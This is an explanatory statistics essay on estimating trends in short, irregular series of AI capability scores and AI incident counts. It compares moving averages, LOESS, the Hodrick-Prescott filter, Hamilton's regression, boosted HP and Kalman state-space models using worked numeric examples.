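# Separating trend from noise in short, break-prone series of AI capability and AI incidents

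## What does a trend filter do, and what makes AI data hard for it?

A trend filter is a rule for estimating the trend in a series of observations. The trend is the slow-moving part of the series, and the noise is the short-lived fluctuation around it, which comes from measurement error and from events with no lasting effect. Economists have long used trend filters on output, prices and money. Researchers now also try to separate trend from noise in two newer kinds of series, scores of AI capability and counts of incidents in which AI systems cause harm.

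People who consult these series mostly want to know how fast they are growing now and whether that rate has changed in the last few months. Trend filters do worst on these questions, and AI data add further difficulties.

### Observation, trend and noise

The basic model has three terms:

y(t) = τ(t) + ε(t)

Here y(t) is the observation at date t, τ(t) is the trend and ε(t) is the noise. Only y(t) is observed, and infinitely many pairs of τ and ε add up to the same y, so the split cannot be determined from the data alone. The analyst has to add an assumption, normally that the trend bends slowly while the noise changes from one observation to the next, and has to choose how slowly. If the trend can bend freely, it runs through every point and leaves no noise, whereas a trend that cannot bend is a straight line, and every departure from it counts as noise, including a real change of pace.

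The equation applies directly to a score on a linear scale, where one point means the same at every height. The slope of the trend is then so many points per year. A quantity that grows exponentially needs a logarithm first. If a quantity H doubles every D months, and measurement errors multiply it instead of adding to it, then

log₂ H(t) = log₂ H(0) + t/D + ε(t)

and the trend is again a straight line, with a slope of 1/D doublings per month. The logarithm also puts errors on an equal footing: an estimate that is 20% too high moves the logged series by the same amount whether the true value is two minutes or two hours. Pollock, in *Trend Estimation and De-Trending*, works with the logarithm of the US money stock for a series of this kind. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), a report from a research organisation that tracks AI progress, treats one of the main AI series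 the same way.

Counts need a different treatment because their noise depends on their level. In the simplest model, the count for a period follows a Poisson distribution, the standard distribution for counts of independent events, and the trend is the logarithm of the expected count. The typical chance deviation is the square root of the expected count. If 16 incidents are expected in a year, the actual count typically differs by about 4, or 25%, through chance alone. If 400 are expected, it differs by about 20, or 5%. Real incidents often cluster, as when one faulty product harms many people, and this makes the scatter wider than the Poisson model predicts.

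### One-sided and two-sided estimates

Most simple filters are weighted averages of neighbouring observations. One that Pollock discusses gives half the weight to the current observation and a quarter to each neighbour:

trend(t) = ¼ y(t−1) + ½ y(t) + ¼ y(t+1)

This estimate is two-sided because it uses data from before and after the date in question. A one-sided estimate, such as the average of the latest three observations, uses only data up to that date. That average lags behind any steadily rising series. If the series climbs by one point a month, for example, the average always equals the previous month's value. Pollock explains that a one-sided average can only delay what it passes on, whereas in a symmetric two-sided filter the later observations cancel the delay that the earlier ones introduce.

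The symmetric filter needs later observations, and there are none at the end point, the latest date in the series. Pollock calls this the problem of overhang. With n weights on each side, the analyst must either leave the last n observations without an estimate or make n forecasts to replace the missing data, and he warns that such forecasts "might be of doubtful accuracy". Suppose the values are 10, 12, 14 and 16. An analyst who forecasts 18 for the next date gets a trend of 16 at the end point. If the next value turns out to be 22, the same formula revises that estimate to 17, even though the original four values haven't changed.

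Such a change is a revision. Revisions also happen when the publisher of the series corrects an old value. Both kinds occur in AI data, often in the same month.

### Two kinds of break, and a fluke

A break is an abrupt and lasting change in a series. In a level shift the trend jumps and then continues at its old rate. In a slope change it bends at some date and grows at a new rate from then on. With a straight-line trend and a break at date T, both fit into one formula:

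τ(t) = a + b·t, before T
τ(t) = a + b·t + c + d·(t − T), from T onwards

The number c is the size of the jump and d is the change in slope. The slope ratio, the new growth rate divided by the old one, equals (b + d)/b. A series can have a jump and a change in slope at once, and one of the models in Epoch AI's report allows for that.

After a jump of three points, the series stays three points above its old path for good, but after a slope change the gap keeps widening. At first, both can look the same as a single reading that measurement error has pushed off the trend. Suppose an index has risen by one point a month, reaching 106 in month 6, and a single reading is typically off by three points. The reading for month 7 is 110, where the old trend implied 107. The table shows the readings to expect under each explanation if there is no further error.

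| Explanation for the 110 | Month 7 | Month 8 | Month 9 | Month 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unlucky observation, trend unchanged | 110 | 108 | 109 | 110 |
| Level shift of 3 points | 110 | 111 | 112 | 113 |
| Slope change from 1 to 4 points a month | 110 | 114 | 118 | 122 |

After month 7 the three explanations fit equally well. A month 8 reading of 111 would match the level shift exactly, but it would also be only one typical error above the first row and one below the third. By month 10 the slope change can be told apart from the other two, since 122 is three typical errors from 113. The fluke and the level shift are still hard to tell apart, because they differ by three points on average over months 8 to 10, and the average of three readings is typically off by about 1.7. Real cases are harder, because the analyst also has to estimate the old line from a handful of points, whereas here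 it was known exactly.

### Three sources of AI data

METR, a research organisation that tests how well AI systems carry out tasks on their own, publishes the time horizon, a measure from *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). Each observation is one AI model. METR runs the model six times on each task in a suite of software tasks, fits a curve for the chance of success against the time a skilled human needs, and reads off the task length at which the curve crosses 50% (*Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*). The horizon measures task difficulty, not how long a model works. When METR (2026) released version 1.1 of the measure, with 228 tasks, it re-estimated 14 of the 33 models from the first version, 11 of them at the frontier. It added eight more models between February and May 2026. The observations follow release dates, with gaps because METR lacks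 the capacity to test every notable model. Old values also change when METR revises its tasks or methods. The new tasks cut the estimate for one version of OpenAI's GPT-4 from 8.5 minutes to 3.6 and raised the one for GPT-5 from 138 minutes to 214. In March 2026 METR corrected a mistake in the curve fitting, and this lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20% and those of earlier models by less (METR, 2026).

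The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines each AI model's results on many benchmarks, or standard tests, into one score. *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) describes the method. Each model has a capability C, each benchmark has a difficulty D and a slope α, and the model's expected result on the benchmark is σ(α[C − D]), where σ is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1. One observation is again one model, with results on at least four benchmarks. The scale is linear but its units are arbitrary, and Epoch AI fixes them by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Epoch AI's table of 1 September 2026 has more than 200 models. Counting from GPT-4 in March 2023, 18 of them beat every earlier model, at intervals of 16 to 352 days. Because Epoch AI fits all capabilities and difficulties together, new results can change the score of a model that nobody has retested.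 Kimi K2, from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored 134.87 in an earlier edition of the table and 140.58 in the September 2026 edition.

Incident data come from archives such as the AI Incident Database, whose editors work from public sources. *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) defines an incident as an alleged event of harm or near harm in which an AI system played a part. Several press reports of one event count as one incident. A trend is fitted to the number of incidents per period, and Our World in Data's *Annual reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* (2026) has 14 such counts, one for each year from 2012 to 2025. The observations are evenly spaced because the analyst chooses the period. Monthly counts would give twelve times as many points, but each would be smaller and so noisier relative to its size. Counts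 for past years can change, because editors add old incidents late and may remove one if later reporting undermines the claim that AI was involved. The reporting delay also makes counts for the latest periods too low. The standard for inclusion changes too, because the AI Incident Database keeps adding to its rules for accepting reports.

### How these series differ from economic ones

Pollock's money-stock series has 132 evenly spaced monthly observations, while the AI series have between ten and thirty useful points. A symmetric filter with four weights on each side can't give a proper estimate for the last four points, which make up 3% of Pollock's series but 22% of the 18 ECI records. It is also hard to estimate the size of the noise from a short series, and the analyst needs to know that size before calling any departure from the trend unusual.

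Uneven spacing undermines a filter's weights. A weight of one quarter on the previous observation makes sense when that observation is always a month old, but in the ECI it may be two weeks old or almost a year old. A straight line fitted against calendar dates accounts for the uneven gaps, but a filter that uses only the order of the observations treats them as equal.

Analysts also have to choose which models to include. Companies release small, cheap models alongside large ones. Meta, for example, released versions of Llama 3.1 on the same day that score 115 and 129 on the ECI. An average over all releases would partly track the mix of products, so analysts usually keep only frontier records, meaning models that scored higher than every earlier model when they came out. This gives a cleaner series, but its noise is unusual because records never fall. A model is also more likely to count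 as a record if the error in its score happened to be favourable. That inflated score is then the one the next model has to beat, so the next model may be better and still be left out. The margin for inclusion can be small compared with the uncertainty in the scores. GPT-5 Pro counts as an ECI record by 0.29 points over GPT-5, while its own 90% interval runs from 148.9 to 152.5.

Epoch AI's report therefore repeats its analysis with three other versions of the data. One keeps only the main numbered releases of three large companies. Another carries the best score so far forward to every day, and the last draws a straight line from each record to the next, so that a burst of releases is not mistaken for faster progress. Either daily version would turn the 18 ECI records into nearly 1,200 values without adding any information.

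Finally, measurement error differs from point to point, whereas a textbook filter assumes the same amount of noise in each. In the September 2026 table, the 90% interval is 2.8 points wide for OpenAI's o1 and 9.3 for GPT-4. If measurement error were the only noise, o1 should get about eleven times the weight of GPT-4 in a fitted trend. Epoch AI's report weights all points equally. This is defensible where models scatter around the trend for reasons other than measurement error, but it gives poorly measured models as much influence as the rest. The errors are also correlated. All time horizons are estimated from the same pool of tasks, so a change to that pool moves many points together, and averaging over models will not remove that shared shift.

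One of the time-horizon paper's main authors, writing for METR (2026), warned that many people overstate how precise the measurements are. They are least precise for the strongest models, because a test gives little information about a model that passes nearly all of it. For Claude Opus 4.5, the upper bound of METR's interval was 4.4 times the estimate with the old task suite and is 2.3 times the estimate with the new one. METR calls its measurements above 16 hours unreliable. The strongest models are usually also the newest, so the largest errors tend to fall at the end of the series, where there are no later observations to correct them.

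## How do smoothing filters separate trend from noise?

The averaging that removes noise also blurs real changes in the trend, so the analyst has to decide how much blur to accept.

### Moving averages

A centred moving average replaces each value with the plain average of a window around it. Consider a series with no noise at all:

1, 2, 3, 4, 6, 8, 10

It rises by 1 per step up to the value 4 and by 2 per step after that. The correct trend is the series itself. But the three-point average at the bend is (3 + 4 + 6)/3 = 4.33, and the five-point average is (2 + 3 + 4 + 6 + 8)/5 = 4.6. Both are too high, because the values after the bend lie further above 4 than the values before it lie below. This systematic error is called bias. With k values on each side of the centre and a change in slope of d, the bias at the bend is

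d · k(k + 1) / (2(2k + 1))

which grows almost in proportion to the width of the window. Where the series is straight there is no bias. The five-point average is also off by 0.2 at the values 3 and 6, so a sharp bend comes out as a curve, and its date becomes harder to read. A jump suffers in the same way: a three-point average turns the jump in 0, 0, 0, 3, 3, 3 into a ramp that passes through 1 and 2.

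The wide window reduces noise more. If every value carries independent noise with variance σ², the average of three values has a noise variance of σ²/3 and the average of five has σ²/5. The expected squared error is the squared bias plus this variance. At the bend, with σ = 1, it is 0.11 + 0.33 = 0.44 for three points and 0.36 + 0.20 = 0.56 for five, so the narrow window is better. With σ = 2, the totals are 1.44 and 1.16, so the wide window is better. The two tie when σ is about 1.37. The best width therefore depends on how large the noise is compared with the change in slope, and someone looking for a recent break in an AI series knows neither well.

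The weights need not be equal. The share of the noise variance that remains is the sum of the squared weights. The weights ¼, ½, ¼ give 4.25 at the bend and leave 37.5% of the variance, so they have less bias than the plain three-point average but let through slightly more noise. They are the narrowest of the binomial filters that Pollock describes, whose weights approach a normal curve as the window widens.

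### Local regression

An analyst could also fit one curve to the whole series. Pollock fitted a fifth-degree polynomial to the logarithm of the US money stock. The residuals (the data minus the fitted curve) still contained a slow wave with a period of roughly four years, which belonged in the trend.

Local regression, usually called LOESS, fits a separate line for each date instead. The analyst takes the q observations nearest the date and fits a straight line to them by weighted least squares, giving closer observations more weight. The line's value at that date is the trend estimate. The usual weight is (1 − u³)³, where u is an observation's distance from the date divided by the distance of the farthest of the q observations. At the bend in the example, with q = 7, the weights at distances 0, 1, 2 and 3 are 1, 0.89, 0.35 and 0. The estimate is 4.46, and 23% of the noise variance remains.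 Both figures lie between those of the three-point and five-point averages.

LOESS suits AI releases better than a moving average in one respect, because it can measure distance in days and so account for the uneven gaps between ECI records. But its window holds a fixed number of observations, so it covers more calendar time where records are sparse. The trend looks smoother there only because companies released fewer record models.

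Many programs also offer a robust version, which fits the curve once, reduces the weight of observations far from it, and fits again. This protects the trend against a single bad measurement. But the first few observations after a real break are also far from the curve, so the robust version can discount them too.

### The Hodrick-Prescott filter

The Hodrick-Prescott (HP) filter, which economists use widely, estimates the trend at all dates together. It chooses the values τ(t) that minimise

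Σ [y(t) − τ(t)]² + λ Σ [τ(t+1) − 2τ(t) + τ(t−1)]²

The first sum measures how badly the trend fits the data. The bracket in the second sum is a second difference, the change in the trend's slope from one step to the next, so this sum measures how much the trend bends. The smoothing parameter λ sets the price of bending. The minimum has an exact solution, which Hall and Thomson (2021) give in *Does Hamilton's OLS Regression Provide a "better alternative" to the Hodrick-Prescott Filter?*:

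τ̂ = (I + λD′D)⁻¹ y

Here y is the column of T observations, I is the identity matrix, and D is a matrix with T − 2 rows. Each row of D contains the numbers 1, −2, 1, so Dy lists the second differences of y. Each trend value is therefore a weighted average of all the observations. The weights depend on λ, the length of the series and the position of the date, but not on the observed values.

When λ is close to zero, bends add almost no penalty, and the trend runs almost exactly through every observation. When λ is very large, even small bends add a large penalty, and the trend approaches the ordinary least-squares line. In the example, the unsmoothed series has no misfit and only one nonzero second difference, equal to 1, so its total penalty is λ. The least-squares line has no bends, so its total penalty is its misfit, 1.86. When λ exceeds 1.86, the straight line has a lower total penalty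 than the unsmoothed series, but a gentle curve has a lower total than either.

The table compares the filters at the bend. The HP figures come from applying the formula to the seven values.

| Filter | Trend at the bend (correct value 4) | Share of noise variance left |
|---|---|---|
| Three-point average | 4.33 | 33% |
| Five-point average | 4.60 | 20% |
| LOESS, seven neighbours | 4.46 | 23% |
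| HP, λ = 1 | 4.31 | 31% |
| HP, λ = 6.25 | 4.58 | 18% |
| HP, λ = 100 | 4.83 | 14% |
| HP, λ = 1600 | 4.86 | 14% |
| Straight line | 4.86 | 14% |

With λ = 1, the HP filter does slightly better than the three-point average on both counts because it also uses the outer observations. It still faces the same trade-off, and because it squares the second differences, it penalizes sharp bends especially heavily. A single bend of 1 adds λ to the total, whereas ten bends of 0.1 together add only λ/10, so the filter spreads a sudden change of slope over many dates. A penalty on absolute values would add the same amount in both cases. ℓ1 trend filtering, a method for finding breaks, is based on this kind of penalty.

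### Where the usual values of λ come from

The standard λ for quarterly data is 1600. *An Exploration of Trend-Cycle Decomposition Methodologies in Simulated Data* (Hodrick, 2020) explains how this value was chosen. Robert Hodrick and Edward Prescott, after whom the filter is named, judged that a 5% departure of US output from its trend was moderately large, as was a change of one eighth of a percentage point in the growth rate within a quarter. In a simple model with independent random shocks, the right λ is the squared ratio of these two sizes, (5 ÷ ⅛)² = 1600. They said that the model was false and used it only as a guide. They also reported that the main statistics for US output changed little between λ = 400 and λ = 6400.

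For other frequencies, economists rescale this number. *The boosted HP filter is more general than you might think* (Mei, Phillips and Shi, 2022) uses 129,600 for monthly data and 6.25 for annual data. Both follow from a fourth-power rule (1600 × 3⁴ = 129,600 and 1600 ÷ 4⁴ = 6.25). Some work on annual data uses 100 instead, which is 16 times as large and gives a stiffer trend.

None of these values applies to AI releases, because the fourth-power rule needs a fixed interval between observations, and the longest gap between ECI records is 22 times the shortest. The λ that suits the shortest gap is therefore 22⁴, or about 234,000, times the λ that suits the longest. An analyst can avoid this problem by putting the records on a monthly grid, but then has to fill in the empty months.

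The length of the series also matters. Hall and Thomson note that, at λ = 1600, the weights in the middle of a quarterly series settle into a fixed pattern only if the series has about 50 observations or more. In a series of 20, the ends affect every estimate. A filter's stiffness can be expressed as its effective number of parameters, which is 2 for a straight line. On 20 evenly spaced observations, the HP trend has about 2.2 effective parameters with λ = 1600 and between five and six with λ = 6.25. With λ = 1600, almost all of an acceleration halfway through such a series would end up in the residuals.

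Setting λ to 1600 relies on an assumption about the US economy, and there is no comparable assumption about AI that analysts would generally accept. Suppose an index's monthly values scatter by two points around the trend. An analyst who thinks the monthly gain typically changes by 0.1 points from one month to the next gets λ = (2/0.1)² = 400. One who thinks it changes by 0.5 points gets 16. But analysts use the filter partly to find out how readily the growth rate changes. It is safer to compute the trend for a wide range of λ, as Hodrick and Prescott did, and to distrust any acceleration that appears for only some of those values.

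### Hamilton's case against the filter

The best-known criticism of the HP filter is *Why You Should Never Use the Hodrick-Prescott Filter*, by the econometrician James Hamilton (2016; published in *The Review of Economics and Statistics* in 2018). It mainly concerns the residual left after the filter removes the trend. Economists call this residual the cycle and study it for its own sake because it contains booms and recessions.

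Hamilton's main objection to the HP filter is that it creates patterns. When it is applied to a random walk, a series in which each value equals the previous one plus an unpredictable step, the residuals move in smooth waves, so past residuals predict later ones. The shape of these waves depends only on λ. Hamilton shows the same effect in US stock prices and consumer spending from 1950 to 2016. Their quarterly changes are almost unpredictable, but their HP residuals are highly predictable, both from their own past and from each other. The filter could likewise produce a run of AI models above the trend followed by a run below it.

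Hamilton also objects that the trend behaves differently at the end of the sample than in the middle, and that the usual λ of 1600 contradicts the data. The HP trend is the best estimate under a specific state-space model, in which the slope takes random steps and λ is the ratio of two variances. Hamilton estimated those variances for 13 US series and found values of λ from 0.02 for employment to 9.6 for the real interest rate, with 0.25 for GDP. These estimates aren't decisive, because the model assumes that the noise in one quarter is independent of the noise in the next. Recessions last longer than a quarter, so the fitted model treats much of them as movement of the trend, which lowers the estimate of λ. The estimates do show that 1600 is based on judgement rather than a fit to the data.

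In place of the filter, Hamilton proposes a regression. For quarterly data it is

y(t+8) = β₀ + β₁y(t) + β₂y(t−1) + β₃y(t−2) + β₄y(t−3) + v(t+8)

The fitted value is the trend at date t + 8, and the residual v is the cycle. The trend is therefore the value one would have forecast two years earlier from the four latest observations. Hamilton chose two years because forecasts that far ahead fail mainly when a recession or recovery comes in between. The method needs no λ, and in large samples it gives stable residuals for many kinds of growing series, even if the analyst doesn't know which kind the series is. For a random walk, the cycle reduces to the difference y(t+8) − y(t).

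### What the regression costs a short series

Each equation uses an observation at t + 8 and four more from t − 3 to t, so it spans twelve dates, and the first eleven dates have no trend value. A series of twenty observations therefore gives only nine equations to estimate five coefficients. That leaves four degrees of freedom for judging how well the forecast works.

The AI series are often shorter than that. The 18 ECI records, in release order, would give seven equations, although a lead of eight releases has no particular meaning. On a quarterly grid, the 15 quarters from March 2023 to September 2026 give four equations, too few to determine five coefficients. Hamilton suggests a lead of two for annual data, so with four lags the 14 annual incident counts give nine equations.

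The nine equations from twenty observations also contain less information than nine independent equations would. For a random walk, each residual is the sum of eight successive steps, and neighbouring residuals share seven of them. Among the nine residuals, only the first and the last have no step in common. Hamilton warns that small samples can depart further from the theory as the number of coefficients grows, and that a longer lead requires a longer series. As a check, he recommends the plain eight-step difference, which has no coefficients to estimate and would give twelve values from twenty observations.

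After a break, the regression behaves very differently from a smoother. Suppose its coefficients describe the old trend correctly, and the series then starts to climb by 1 more per step than before. The forecasts continue the old line for eight more steps, by which time the series is 8 above it, and the method assigns that whole gap to the cycle. Such large residuals would be a useful warning that something has changed, but the fitted values are a poor estimate of the current trend.

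### The replies to Hamilton

Several economists have tested whether the regression avoids the faults of the HP filter. Moura (2022), in *Why you should never use the Hodrick-Prescott filter*, a comment on Hamilton's article, applied the regression to the same two series, stock prices and consumption. The correlation between one quarter's residual and the next was 0.89 for stock prices and 0.90 for consumption, compared with 0.76 and 0.81 with the HP filter. These correlations are high because successive residuals cover overlapping steps. With a lead of eight quarters, the overlap alone produces a correlation of 7/8 in a random walk. The objection that the HP filter produces persistent waves therefore applies to the regression too.

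Moura adds that the regression's trend lags the data by two years. During the stock market boom of the late 1990s and the crash that followed, the trend rose and fell eight quarters after prices did. He also considers the choice of lead as arbitrary as the choice of λ, since a lead of four quarters would be just as easy to defend and would halve the variance of the residuals when the series is a random walk. He concludes that the two methods complement each other.

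Hodrick compared Hamilton's regression with the HP filter on simulated data, for which he knew the true cycle. He generated several kinds of series that resemble the logarithm of US output, with 5,000 runs of 289 quarters for each. When the series was a random walk, the typical error in the estimated cycle was 0.63% for Hamilton's regression and 2.06% for the HP filter. The HP filter did better when the series combined a separate cycle with a smooth trend whose average growth fell twice, from about 1% per quarter to 0.78% and then 0.55%. Its error was then 0.85%, compared with 1.68% for Hamilton's regression.

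This result seems encouraging for anyone who suspects a change of slope, but two features of the test limit how far it applies to AI data. First, each growth rate lasted for about 96 quarters, nearly five times the length of a whole AI series. Second, the two cases used different definitions of the correct answer. A random walk has no separate trend and cycle, so Hodrick scored both methods against Hamilton's definition of the cycle, the error of a two-year forecast. In the case with falling growth, he scored them against the cycle he had added. He expected each method to do better in the case that suited it, and each did.

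In another simulation in the same paper, the trend is a random walk whose average growth also drifts. The HP filter had an error of 2.13% and the regression 3.17% when they were scored against the cycle built into the series. The regression did slightly better when they were scored against the two-year forecast error, at 1.96% against 2.02%. The dispute is therefore partly about how to define a trend. Someone who wants to know how fast AI capability is growing now is looking for a slowly changing path beneath noisy measurements, which is the HP definition. Hamilton's definition suits someone who wants to know how far recent results depart from what people would have expected based on earlier ones.

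### Boosting the HP filter

Peter Phillips and Zhentao Shi responded to Hamilton by modifying the HP filter instead of replacing it. Their boosted HP filter, which Mei and colleagues describe and extend, applies the HP filter again to the residuals from the first pass, adds any trend they still contain to the trend estimate, and repeats the step on the new residuals. If S is the matrix (I + λD′D)⁻¹, the residuals after m passes are (I − S)ᵐy.

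If one pass leaves 40% of a slow movement in the residuals, a second leaves 16% and a third 6.4%. The result depends less on the initial λ because more passes can correct a trend that starts out too stiff. But each pass also lets more noise into the trend, and after enough passes the trend would reproduce the data. In the seven-value example with λ = 6.25, a second pass improves the estimate at the bend from 4.58 to 4.42 but raises the share of noise variance left in the trend from 18% to 25%. Phillips and Shi therefore stop at the pass that minimises a criterion similar to the Bayesian information criterion, a standard score that weighs closeness of fit against complexity.

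The boosted trend for US GDP dips slightly in the recession of 2008–09, while the ordinary HP trend keeps rising. Mei and colleagues prove that the boosted filter recovers a wide class of trends, including polynomial trends with breaks. At a break, the estimate converges to the midpoint between the trend's values just before and after it.

The proof is asymptotic, so it describes what happens as the number of observations n grows without limit and puts no bound on the error at any particular n. The number of passes must also grow, but more slowly than n. The break stays at a fixed fraction of the sample, so the number of observations on each side grows with n. The theorem also makes λ proportional to the fourth power of n. If 1600 is right for 100 observations, the value for twenty is 2.56, so the theory does not support using the quarterly value on a series that short.

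Simulations are a better guide to finite samples, but the shortest series that Mei and colleagues simulated has 100 observations. In one experiment, the first half of each series has no trend, and a strong, irregular trend begins in the middle. With 100 observations, the mean squared error is 109 for the ordinary HP filter and 41 for the boosted one. With 300, the errors are 35 and 32. Boosting therefore helped more in the shorter series, but the boosted filter's error was still 28% higher at 100 observations than at 300. For a similar trend without a break, the difference was only 5%. A shortage of data thus reduces the filter's accuracy most when the trend has a break, and extrapolating from 100 observations to twenty would be guesswork. The paper also reports large errors for an autoregression, but this appears to forecast one quarter ahead, not eight as Hamilton's method does, so the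 comparison is weak evidence against his method.

Mei and colleagues leave out the first and last four observations of each series, where the trend is hardest to estimate, when they compute the error. In a series of twenty observations with a break after the fifteenth, the score would include only one of the five observations that follow the break.

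## How do state-space models estimate a trend and its uncertainty?

The smoothing filters give a trend line without a margin of error, and the analyst has to judge how stiff the line should be. A state-space model assumes that the trend moves in random steps that can't be observed directly. Once the analyst sets the typical sizes of the steps and the noise, the model gives the best estimate of the trend at every date and the likely size of its error. The data can help determine those sizes, though a short series often doesn't help much.

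### The local level model and the Kalman filter

The simplest version is the local level model:

y(t) = τ(t) + ε(t), where ε(t) has variance σ²_ε
τ(t) = τ(t−1) + η(t), where η(t) has variance σ²_η

The shocks ε and η are independent and normal with mean zero, so the trend is a random walk. The signal-to-noise ratio q = σ²_η/σ²_ε determines how closely the estimated trend follows the data. When q = 0, the trend never moves, and its best estimate is the plain average of the data. When q is very large, the estimate follows each new observation almost completely.

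The Kalman filter, which dates from 1960, takes the observations in order and updates its estimate of the trend after each one. Suppose the noise variance is 9, so a reading is typically off by 3 points, and the trend's steps have a variance of 1.5. Suppose also that the data up to last month give an estimate of 106 with an error variance of 3.

The filter first predicts this month's reading. A random walk has no expected direction, so the forecast is still 106, but the trend has taken another unseen step and the error variance rises to 3 + 1.5 = 4.5. Then the new reading arrives, say 112. It exceeds the forecast by 6, and this difference is the surprise. The surprise combines the forecast's error with the noise, so its variance is 4.5 + 9 = 13.5. Finally, the filter corrects the forecast by a fraction of the surprise, called the gain:

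K = 4.5/13.5 = 1/3
new estimate = 106 + ⅓ × 6 = 108
new error variance = (1 − ⅓) × 4.5 = 3

The same update works for a trend with several components, with matrices in place of the variances, as in *Nonlinear Bayesian Estimation* (2017).

The error variance is back at 3, so the gain will be ⅓ again next month. The variance would also be 3 if the reading had been 160. With fixed noise variances, the filter's margin of error depends on how many readings there are and when they arrive, but not on their values. The analyst therefore has to check separately whether the surprises are about as large as the model implies. Here a surprise of 6 is unremarkable, because the model implies a typical size of √13.5, or about 3.7. *SpecKCast* (2026), a paper on speeding up diffusion models, uses this comparison to correct the assumed noise levels as the filter runs.

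### How quickly the filter absorbs a jump

The steady gain K depends on P, the variance of the forecast error divided by the noise variance. *Exponentially weighted estimands and the exponential family* (2025) gives the equations K = P/(P + 1) and P = K + q, which combine to give P² − qP − q = 0. For q = 1, P is 1.62 and K is 0.62. For q = 0.1, P is 0.37 and K is 0.27.

After the trend jumps, each new observation closes a fraction K of the remaining gap between the filter's estimate and the trend, so the estimate covers 1 − (1 − K)ⁿ of the jump after n observations. The table's rows on jumps and lags exclude noise, and its errors are in multiples of the noise's standard deviation.

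| | q = 1 | q = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Steady gain | 0.62 | 0.27 |
| Share of a one-unit jump absorbed after one observation | 62% | 27% |
| After two | 85% | 47% |
| After three | 94% | 61% |
| Lag behind a series that rises by 1 per step | 0.62 | 2.70 |
| Typical error of the one-sided estimate | 0.79 | 0.52 |
| Typical error of the two-sided estimate, mid-series | 0.67 | 0.40 |

For much of a short series, the gain has not yet settled to its steady value. If nothing is known about the starting level, the first gain is 1, because the estimate depends entirely on the first reading. For q = 0.1, the next four gains are 0.52, 0.38, 0.33 and 0.30, so a jump at the third observation moves the estimate more than an equal jump at the twentieth.

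### What later data add

The Kalman filter is one-sided, so its estimate at each date uses only observations up to that date. The Kalman smoother works backwards from the end of the series, correcting each of the filter's estimates using later observations. In the middle of a long series with q = 1, the smoothed trend gives the current observation a weight of 0.45, each neighbour 0.17 and each of the next pair 0.07. Like other symmetric filters, the smoother has no lag but blurs a jump on both sides. At the first date after a one-unit jump, the smoothed estimate has risen by 0.72, compared with 0.62 for the filter. At the last date before the jump, it has already risen by 0.28, although the true value is still zero.

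The one-sided and two-sided estimates coincide at the end point, where there are no later data, but Hamilton shows that they can differ greatly elsewhere. The two-sided HP trend of US stock prices is almost flat through the 2000s, and the 2008 crash appears as a temporary dip. The one-sided trend rises in each expansion and falls in each recession, because an observer in early 2009, for example, could not have known that prices were about to recover.

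### Adding a slope

The local level model suits a series with no persistent direction. AI capability keeps rising, and the table shows that with q = 0.1 the filter would trail a steady rise of one point a month by 2.7 points indefinitely. The local linear trend model removes this lag by giving the trend a slope β, which can also change:

y(t) = τ(t) + ε(t)
τ(t+1) = τ(t) + β(t) + η(t)
β(t+1) = β(t) + ζ(t)

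The model now has three variances: one for the noise ε, one for the shocks η that shift the level, and one for the shocks ζ that change the slope. It uses each surprise to correct its estimates of both the level and the slope, which have separate gains.

The HP filter is the special case in which the level has no shocks of its own. If every η is zero, the second difference τ(t+1) − 2τ(t) + τ(t−1) equals β(t) − β(t−1), which is a single slope shock. Under normal shocks, and with no prior knowledge of the starting level and slope, the most probable trend is the one that minimises

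Σ [y(t) − τ(t)]²/σ²_ε + Σ [τ(t+1) − 2τ(t) + τ(t−1)]²/σ²_ζ

Multiplying by σ²_ε turns this into the HP objective with λ = σ²_ε/σ²_ζ. Hamilton notes that analysts often compute the HP trend by running the Kalman smoother with a very large initial variance.

The state-space form also provides the missing margin of error. In the monthly index from the discussion of λ, the scatter is 2 points and the slope typically changes by 0.1 points a month, so λ is 400. Once the filter's gains are steady, an observation one point above the forecast raises the estimated level by 0.27 points and the estimated slope by 0.04 points a month. The estimate of the current slope has a standard error of about 0.25 points a month. After a lasting change of slope, the estimate reflects only about 20% of the change after three observations and about half after six. A change of slope therefore takes much longer to register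 than a jump does in either column of the table.

### When the variance of trend changes falls to zero

So far we have assumed that the variances are known. In practice, the analyst usually estimates them by maximum likelihood, choosing the values that make the observed data most probable. In a short series, the estimated variance of the trend's movements is often exactly zero.

The reason is easiest to see in the local level model. The variance of the changes in y from one date to the next is σ²_η + 2σ²_ε, and the covariance of neighbouring changes is −σ²_ε. The variance of the trend's steps is therefore the variance of the changes plus twice their covariance. In the example with noise variance 9 and step variance 1.5, this is 19.5 − 18 = 1.5, a small difference between two large numbers. A sample of twenty could easily give a variance of 18 and a covariance of −9.5, which would make the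 estimate −1. Maximum likelihood uses the data differently but has the same difficulty. Estima's *Stock Watson JASA 1998*, a statistics program's documentation page, notes that the likelihood can even peak at a negative variance, in which case the program stops at zero because a variance can't be negative.

James Stock and Mark Watson's *Median Unbiased Estimation of Coefficient Variance in a Time-Varying Parameter Model* (1998) measures how often this happens. It expresses the trend's movement as the number of observations times the ratio of a typical trend step to the noise. The table converts the paper's results to a series of twenty observations. One of the two versions of maximum likelihood estimates the unknown starting level as a further parameter, and the other averages over its possible values.

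| Typical trend step relative to noise | Zero estimates, starting level estimated | Zero estimates, starting level averaged out | Zero estimates, median-unbiased method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 96% | 66% | 50% |
| 0.1 | 88% | 57% | 43% |
| 0.25 | 65% | 35% | 24% |
| 0.5 | 30% | 13% | 9% |
| 1 | 7% | 2% | 1% |

When a trend's typical step is a quarter the size of the noise, the trend wanders by about 1.1 standard deviations of the noise over twenty steps. Maximum likelihood would miss this substantial movement entirely in a third to two thirds of cases. These fractions are a rough guide, since the simulations used 500 observations to approximate the large-sample result. They also apply to movements in a level. Stock and Watson study changes in slope by applying the model to growth rates, but the fractions would be different for the growth rates of an AI index, because measurement errors largely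 cancel between successive growth rates.

Estimating the slope's variance as zero does more harm than an ordinary estimation error because the reported uncertainty is then too small as well. In the monthly index with λ = 400, a zero variance turns the model into a straight line. With twenty observations, the reported standard error of the slope is then about 0.08 points a month, less than a third of the correct figure of about 0.25. The fitted model also rules out any future change of pace.

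### Stock and Watson's estimator

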